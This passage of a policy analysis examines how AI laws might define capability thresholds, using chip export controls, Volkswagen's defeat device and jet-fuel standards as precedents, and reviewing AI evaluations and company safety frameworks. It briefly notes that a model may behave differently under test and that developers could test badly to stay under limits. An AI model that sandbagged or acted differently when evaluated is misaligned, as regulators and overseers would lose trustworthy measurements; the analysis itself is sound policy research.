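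American meat inspection shows how a management rule works. After contaminated hamburgers killed four children in 1993, the government required meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could get in, and to monitor and control them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this type of rule in *Management Based Regulation*. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes the results. Inspectors also test for salmonella against an enforceable limit, to check that these controls work. For E. coli there was too little science to support an enforceable limit, so inspectors mainly check that the plant does its own testing. One plant had repeated problems for well over a year before its owner, ConAgra, recalled 19 million pounds of meat. California's requirement that large AI developers publish a safety framework is also a management rule, but no test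 against an enforceable limit checks whether the frameworks work.

Most of this research studies rules that require a certain level of performance, such as a limit on what a factory may emit. Coglianese and colleagues separately list rules that use performance as a trigger, and a capability definition for AI is one of these. Unlike a factory that exceeds its emission limit, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has not broken the law and has only acquired duties.

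Performance rules work best when someone can measure the result reliably, at an affordable cost, and before serious harm occurs. A monitor in a smokestack meets all three conditions. Regulators can't wait for a reactor meltdown to measure it, so they rely on simulations, which can't include every way a rare accident might start. One workshop participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company builds or interprets its simulation so that its plans look safe. Accurate monitoring technology is also sometimes prohibitively expensive to develop, according to a US government finding that May cites.

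Regulating AI by measured capability falls somewhere between regulating smokestacks and regulating reactors. Testers can measure whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in a piece of software, but the test score is only one input to a prediction of whether anyone will use that skill to shut down a hospital.

The workshop report suggests that design standards might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well. The risk from AI is high, but nobody has a training recipe that reliably produces a safe and highly capable model. Regulators can also combine design and performance standards. The Federal Railroad Administration requires passenger cars to have sections that absorb the force of a crash, and sets how much of the force they must absorb in tests. A trigger with both a compute threshold and a capability threshold would be a similar mixture.

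In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese describes the main dangers of regulating by measured performance. Companies may cheat, or meet the letter of a test while defeating its purpose. Regulators may also choose too narrow a goal. When American officials required medicine bottles that children could not open, many adults could not open them either. Frustrated adults left the bottles open, which put children at risk again. Early airbag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and the airbags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. An AI test can go wrong in the same way if its designers consider only one kind of user. If they test a model only with expert biologists, for example, they might find little benefit and miss how much the model helps novices.

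The workshop's organizers searched for a study comparing the effects of performance standards with those of other kinds of rules and found none. More than a decade later, Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still called the case for performance standards largely theoretical. Because there is so little systematic evidence, the debate relies more on individual cases than it ideally should.

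### Chips built to fit under a limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results.

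Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. About a month later, the company had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing speed but a link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similar version of its stronger H100. These versions were legal, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* pointed out that the restrictions had never limited the processors themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

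The department closed the gap a year after opening it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that chips below the old limits could offer nearly the same ability to train AI. The bureau, which is the department's export-control office, dropped the interconnect limit and defined two quantities:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

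performance density = total processing performance / chip area in mm²

The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The table shows how the 2023 rule treated data-center chips bound for China.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License needed, normally refused |
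| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to object |

The density limit is meant to stop a buyer from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. Two chips rated at 2,400 can match one rated at 4,800. If each measures 400 mm², its density is 6.0 and it needs a license despite its low total rating. Export Compliance Daily, a trade news service, reported that officials said the density limit would catch the A800 and H800. Both chips also exceed 4,800, so dropping the interconnect condition would have been enough to catch them.

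The bureau also had to fix its test method. Companies had complained that processing speed could be calculated in several ways and that the 2022 instructions did not specify which one to use, so the new rule gave a single calculation.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a total of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which notification could begin. Its area of 814 mm² gives a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 in the table's last row. The 2023 limits did not count memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Fast memory is valuable when a model is generating long answers. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later.

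In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the license policy. Officials now consider exports to China case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By their makers' figures, the two chips have a total processing performance of about 15,800 and 20,900, so the limit is just above the performance of a chip already on sale. The limit seems to reflect a decision about which chips to sell more than a finding about the level at which chips become dangerous.

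The 2026 policy has better checks on the numbers. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications using a sample it chooses, much as an inspector samples a batch of jet fuel. The exporter must also explain any change to the specifications since the chip's launch.

Despite the approvals, very few H200s had reached China by July, a US official told Congress (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By then, much of the concern had moved to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, which limits on shipments into China do not restrict.

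A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the new threshold. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the output of about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or certain other countries. Linked data centers count together, and a license may also be necessary if a data center's use changes after the original export.

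Drafters of an AI definition should avoid the 2022 structure, which covered a product only if it exceeded both limits. Nvidia could escape the rule by lowering either one. Similarly, if a law applied only to models with high scores in both biology and autonomy, a developer could escape it by weakening one of those capabilities. The notification band and the practice of adding up small units are both worth copying. The band lets officials see which products fall just below the line before they decide whether to move it. Adding up small units matters because many copies of a modest model may together achieve what legislators feared from one strong model.

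The comparison makes AI testing look better than it is in other ways. Unlike a model's capability, a chip's total processing performance can be calculated from its design and stays the same after the sale. Nvidia also had to make the A800 worse at something to get under the limit, whereas a developer can get under a limit by testing its model badly, without making the model any worse.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

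New Zealand's trouble with building regulation came from a performance rule that almost nobody could check. The Building Act of 1991 replaced a code that prescribed materials and methods with one that stated the results buildings had to achieve. The new code took effect on January 1, 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the change was meant to help the economy by encouraging innovation and efficiency in construction.

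Homes began to leak within a few years. Many had walls of synthetic stucco or large cladding panels, and water that got behind them could not easily escape. May cites reports of up to 18,000 affected homes, along with many apartment buildings. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the liability at NZ$11.3 billion.

May argues that this happened because the law gave builders freedom without making anyone accountable for the result. The code had broad aims, such as protecting health and property, but too little detail on keeping out water. No approved method existed for showing that a wall was weathertight, and the Act did not specify inspections during construction. Local officials often had no way to judge the unfamiliar cladding systems that builders proposed.

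Owners and developers could also choose whether the local authority or a private certifier judged their buildings, and the authority had to accept the certifier's approval. Many certifiers were poorly trained, and the national body responsible for them did not vet them properly. Developers could also build where officials were lenient. May calls the outcome a race to the bottom in approval standards. After the leaks became public, insurers stopped covering certifiers, which put many of them out of work. Several large building firms went into receivership, and owners turned to suing local councils.

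Information about failures moved slowly as well. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes this to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. An official who noticed wet walls in one suburb had no reliable way to alert officials approving the same type of wall elsewhere.

May doesn't think that performance-based regulation caused the leaks in New Zealand. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until the code was updated, while New Zealand let the problem grow into a crisis. Both official inquiries in New Zealand supported keeping a performance-based code. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the system introduced there in 2004 as more conservative than the old one but still performance-based.

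An AI law should first avoid setting a capability threshold without an agreed way to show whether a model is above or below it. The law should also name who is responsible for a wrong result, and it should not require the regulator to accept a certificate from an examiner the developer picked. When a model that testers placed below the threshold later does something they thought it couldn't, everyone who uses the same test has to be told.

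The comparison with AI is weaker on the number of firms to supervise and the time it takes to find problems. New Zealand had to supervise thousands of builders through dozens of local offices, while there are few enough frontier model developers for a single national office to know them all. Defects in a wall also take several winters to appear, but testers can measure a model's abilities the day it is finished, so a developer can't claim that nobody could have known about them at the time.

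### Diesel cars that passed only in the laboratory

Volkswagen's regulators, unlike New Zealand's, had a precise limit and a detailed test method. The US Environmental Protection Agency limited the company's diesel cars to 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. Technicians checked this by running a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew in advance.

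Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. In a test, the wheels spin on rollers while nobody steers. The software ran the exhaust controls at full strength during tests and cut them back on the road. Coglianese notes that the company evaded the emissions limit this way for seven years.

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean under strict American rules. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars with portable analyzers on the exhaust pipes. Their 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the standard laboratory test.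 The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

When California's air regulator and the EPA questioned Volkswagen, the company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but new tests showed that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the agencies refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat emissions tests.

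*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2015) treats the scandal as a warning about regulating by measured performance. The scandal also shows a weakness of the alternative, which is to require specific equipment. The cars carried real exhaust-treatment equipment and could have satisfied such a rule, even though their software didn't use it properly outside the laboratory. Only a performance test somewhere the engineers had not prepared for could reveal that.

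Europe made that kind of measurement compulsory. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. A driver takes the car through town, countryside and motorway for 90 to 120 minutes with a portable analyzer on board. Traffic, weather and hills vary from one trip to the next, so software can't simply match a known pattern.

To test cars on the road, European regulators accepted a looser limit. The laboratory limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, but regulators at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. In 2020 the multiple fell to 1.43 for new vehicle types, or about 114 milligrams. The first multiple gave manufacturers time to adapt, and the second allowed for the lower accuracy of portable equipment. Regulators kept both tests because others can repeat the laboratory results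 and manufacturers find it harder to prepare for the road test.

An AI law could likewise pair a fixed, published test with a second set of tasks that the developer has not seen. The published test would let developers and regulators compare models on the same terms, and the unseen tasks would show whether the first result holds up elsewhere. A large gap between the two scores should be a reason to investigate, even if both are below the threshold.

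Road testing worked so well partly because a diesel car pollutes on every trip. Two cars and a few weeks of driving were enough to reveal the pattern. A model that could help someone make a pathogen may answer millions of ordinary questions without revealing that ability, and regulators can't wait until someone makes a pathogen to find out. Investigators could also look for the instructions that people had written into Volkswagen's software to defeat the test, whereas a model may behave differently under test even though nobody designed it to.

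The West Virginia engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission either, because the cars were already on the market. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, within the limits of the access its developer sells. But they can't access a model that is still in training or used only by the developer's own staff unless the developer agrees or the law gives them a right to.

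## Choosing which capabilities to measure

A fuel that burns cleanly can still freeze at cruising altitude, so D1655 sets separate limits for different properties. A good result on one test does not make up for a bad result on another. A law on AI could do the same, with one limit for help with biological weapons, another for hacking, and so on. It could also set a single limit on general ability, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities implies.

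There are good reasons to use the single limit. AI abilities tend to rise together, because better training usually improves a model's skill in both coding and biology. Developers also have less reason to keep scores low on well-known benchmarks than on a test of hacking, because high benchmark scores help sell the product. This second advantage might fade once high scores brought legal duties.

But general ability can be a poor guide to a particular danger. A developer can remove virology papers from a model's training data and leave most of its other skills intact. A model trained only on genetic sequences may be useless at conversation and coding but still help a specialist alter a virus. A general score would overstate the first model's biological risk and understate the second's.

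### An index built from many benchmarks

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks. A plain average of benchmark scores is misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, deals with this through item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Its statistical model comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper by Ho and colleagues that also estimated a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency:

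expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 4 should score 88%. Models at 7 and 8 should score 99.3% and 99.8%, which are so close that the index needs harder benchmarks to tell them apart.

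*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale and can score a model that has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. The zero point and the units are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A statute that set its limit at a score such as 160 points would also have to name a version of the index, because each new benchmark requires a new fit, which can shift the scores of models that a regulator has already classified.

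Two competent testers with the same table of benchmark scores would get the same index, but they may not have the same table. Anthropic's own version mixes public benchmarks with internal ones that outsiders cannot run. The index is best at ranking models against each other, so it could supply the test that the EU's definition lacks. It is poor at detecting a single dangerous skill, because the formula gives each model only one overall capability score. If a model is far better at virology than at everything else, the fit treats most of the difference as error.

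### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability in hours of human work. Its staff first have skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

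The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. So a horizon of 27 hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The 27 hours is the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

The horizon for reliable work is much shorter than the 50% horizon. If the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length (β ≈ 0.69), the formula reduces to h / (h + t). A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would then have an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. An employer might care about the 99% figure, but an attacker who can try again after each failure may be content with 50%, so 50% is a defensible choice for a law about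 misuse.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. They found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. If a legislature had set its limit at 100 hours that November, models would have reached it in under seven months on this trend.

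The result also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its staff attributed most of the resulting changes in models' horizons to the new tasks and to random variation. Two testers using the same tasks would probably get similar results, but testers who wrote their own might not.

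Longer tasks also take more human time to calibrate. Having three people each do 30 tasks of 27 hours takes 2,430 hours, more than a year of one person's work, and tasks ten times as long would take ten times as many hours. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, which makes those people a less useful yardstick. The time horizon has a more basic limitation as a trigger, because it measures the length of software tasks a model can complete. A long horizon is a concern if the risk is AI agents acting on their own for days, but it is little evidence of whether a model could coach someone through growing a virus.

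### Trials with novices

For biological weapons, the closest thing to a direct test is an experiment with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a design in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in performance between the two groups is the "uplift" from the model.

Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. If a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3%, it triples their chances and adds two percentage points. A law would have to specify which measure to use.

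The choice of task matters even more. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference of one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

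A written plan does not test manual skill, and the lack of that skill stops most beginners. A laboratory trial with only a handful of successes cannot detect a modest benefit. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced. The laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025 and its results appeared the following February, which is too slow for a decision about a model due for release in a month. Two competent teams could easily reach different conclusions about the same model if one recruited chemistry graduates and the other recruited people with no laboratory experience.

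### Cyber ranges

Hacking is easier to test because the whole attack takes place on computers. Testers use a cyber range, which is a simulated network with planted weaknesses. They give the model a starting point and a goal, such as taking control of the network, and count how many steps of the attack it completes. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a range that imitates a company network, where the full attack takes 32 steps.

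*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that the average number of steps completed on that range rose from 1.7 for models released in August 2024 to 9.8 for those released in February 2026, with each model allowed 10 million tokens. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

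Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to a fuel test, because a second laboratory with the same range, tools and token budget should get a similar count. But a count of 20 steps means little on its own, since some steps are far harder than others, and a range can't rank the models that finish it. The institute's range also had no defenders trying to remove the intruder. Success therefore shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network, but not how it would do against a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

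### The lines that companies have drawn

The leading developers already have capability thresholds in their voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the High thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. The company made their definitions more precise in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

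| Framework | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophe; a second threshold covers novel weapons | No threshold | Could replace all of the company's researchers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |
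| OpenAI, "High" | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 wording | Helps people with low or medium resources enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough for the same level of harm | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |

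All three companies treat the hazards separately, as ASTM does, but their lists of hazards differ. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. Whether a model meets that threshold depends on where a company uses the model as well as on what the model can do.

Most of these are loose standards, like the rule against vegetation that is a fire hazard. Two testers could agree on every measurement from a novice trial and still disagree about whether the help was "significant" or "meaningful". OpenAI's cyber threshold covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and somebody has to decide how much hardening is reasonable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 edition, welcomed the edition's new "Tracked Capability Levels" but found that the framework still relied on the company's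 own judgment.

The baselines are more precise. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline avoids the drift in the EU's definition, but testers now have to keep the control group from using modern AI, including the AI built into search engines, and they cannot erase what participants have already learned from it.

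Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would be especially hard to test. It depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists. Judging by the policy's footnote, there are only hundreds of these specialists, so researchers won't be able to recruit a large sample of them for a trial.

Anthropic tried being more specific in its first policy, in 2023, which named tests in advance and required a safety buffer. In 2024 the company replaced both with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The fuel industry, by contrast, waits for a test method before setting a limit. A general argument can work when a company interprets its own standard, but a developer facing a fine is entitled to know which test it failed.

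### May 2025: a line that Anthropic could not rule out

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise the company had to use the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were better protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

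On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that the model could. The trial of weapon acquisition plans was part of the reason. The score was 2.5 times as high as the control group's, which was hard to dismiss but did not establish that anyone could carry out such a plan.

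The decision placed the burden of proof on the developer, much as the EU does for models above 10^25 operations. It also made a vague threshold workable, since the staff only had to agree on whether they could show that the model wasn't dangerous. If the company was wrong, it would have added some unnecessary security and blocked some questions from legitimate biologists.

The same rule becomes less useful as models improve, because developers will eventually be able to rule out few capabilities. Anthropic faced this problem with a different threshold in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, in effect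 replacing a threshold it could not test with a testable comparison between models.

### Measuring the pace of AI research

AI that speeds up AI research matters to a regulator because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. It is also the hardest item on the list to measure. Anthropic's current threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research staff. In its November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to doing so. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of it.

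A footnote in the policy explains what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and get three times as much out of each operation, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, so effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. This is also different from each researcher getting twice as much done, since twice the work rarely produces twice the progress.

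Asking the staff is the easiest way to estimate the speed-up. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a survey of employees. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its earlier research showing that people answer such questions poorly.

Evaluators can also plot the capability index against time and compare its slope in different periods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with Anthropic's version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including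 models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

So two competent analysts could easily disagree about whether a threshold of two had been crossed. An outsider would have even more trouble judging this. In the newsletter essay *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The broader acceleration appears only when the analyst includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

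The slope also cannot show what caused the change, since AI, more staff or more chips could each have steepened it. After eleven weeks inside the company and about fifteen interviews, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the change, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

The pace of research is also a property of a company, because it depends on the model, the people who use it and the computers they have. But a tester can run a copy of a model through a cyber range anywhere in the world. A threshold based on the pace of research therefore belongs with the triggers based on developers, such as research spending.

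### November 2026: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic reworded the threshold twice in 2026, in April and in July. In the July change, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI did a great deal of the research but only kept the pace of progress from slowing, because the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

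Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, whose staff had seen the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures.

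The claim of "less than a factor of 2" was therefore true by a margin of 0.03. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the October assessment and thought that the company now had.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its share sale that the threshold had been met. It based this on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on anything it had seen its current models do. The day before, it had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

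A company has good reason to act on expectations, because a trend in benchmark scores appears only after the research that produced it, and waiting for a clear doubling means finding out late. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR lists forecasts among the evidence that the company redacted. Anthropic said it withheld the material because it could help other developers move faster.

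Anthropic may also have found it easier to declare the threshold met than it would have under its old policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Crossing this threshold now leads to more logging of internal AI work, security research, alignment assessments and outside review. If a law used the same wording to trigger a halt in training, a developer would have a strong reason to interpret 1.97 as below the threshold.

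In May 2025 Anthropic acted because it could not rule out a danger, and in November 2026 it acted because it expected one. No test had produced a score above a stated limit in either case. A law could require developers to report such judgments, and the reports would probably be valuable, but it would be hard to punish a developer for failing to expect a danger.

### Setting the acceptable risk first

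None of the three frameworks explains in numbers why its capability thresholds are set where they are. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for starting with the amount of risk that society will accept. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing a given sum by more than a given number of percentage points. Analysts would then work out which capabilities would raise the risk to that limit, and set the capability thresholds there.

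Aviation already works this way. Regulators want the expected rate of a failure that would destroy a large aircraft to be below one per billion flight hours. Engineers then derive limits for individual parts from that figure.

The calculation for AI looks simple on paper. If N groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the expected number of additional attacks is

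N × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a legislature will accept one additional attack in a thousand years from a given model. The table shows how much that model could multiply each group's chance of success within that limit, using invented figures for the other two quantities.

| Groups that try each year | Chance of success without the model | Largest acceptable multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
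| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Intelligence agencies may have a rough idea of how many groups are trying, but successful attacks are too rare to give a reliable success rate. If the 2.5-fold improvement in Anthropic's planning trial carried over fully to real attacks, which it almost certainly would not, Claude Opus 4 would be well over the limit in the first two rows and well under it in the third.

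Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this objection. They regard risk thresholds as better founded than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions about a model. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the acceptable level of risk, since the public bears it.

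A legislature that picks a capability limit without making the estimate still accepts some level of risk, but doesn't state it. Writing the estimate down would at least show which guess to revise when new evidence arrives. If police found that a hundred groups were trying rather than ten, the acceptable multiple in the example would fall from 2 to 1.1, and the legislature would have to lower the limit on the model's score.

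## Setting the limit and deciding whether a model exceeds it

Until 1980, Jet A-1 had to have a freezing point of −50 °C or lower. As demand grew in the 1970s, some refineries had trouble meeting that limit, so an ASTM task force considered raising it to −47 °C. *Develop an Aviation Fuel Cold Flowability Test to Replace Freezing Point Measurement* (Rickard, 2010) reports that Boeing estimated how cold the fuel in its airliners would get in extreme conditions on northern routes. The estimates ranged from −41 °C in the 727 to −46 °C in the 707, so fuel that froze at −47 °C would not restrict any airline.

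In 1990 IATA's fuel forum and several US airlines asked to raise the limit further, to −40 °C, hoping for cheaper fuel. But measurements in flight showed that in a significant number of cases the fuel got colder than −37 °C, the lowest temperature at which aircraft may use fuel with a −40 °C limit. The industry concluded in 1992 that the change was not justified.

Nobody has measured how much AI capability an attacker needs, so a legislature has nothing like Boeing's tank temperatures to work from, and the first limits will depend heavily on judgment. Even a well-chosen limit is of little use unless the law also specifies how to treat a model that scores close to it.

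### Fuel tests with a known error

Two careful laboratories can test the same fuel and get different results. According to ASTM's *Interlaboratory Studies Program*, every ASTM test method must include a statement of its precision, which has two main figures. Repeatability is the difference that two results should exceed only one time in 20 when one operator correctly tests the same material twice on the same equipment. Reproducibility is the same limit when two different laboratories correctly test the same material.

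Lau's *What Are Repeatability and Reproducibility?* describes a gasoline supplier who measures an octane number of 82.2 and a customer who measures 81.5. If one laboratory had made both measurements, the gap of 0.7 would suggest a mistake, because the method's repeatability is 0.2. But the measurements came from two laboratories, and the gap is within the method's reproducibility of 0.9, so the customer has no good evidence that the gasoline got worse in transit.

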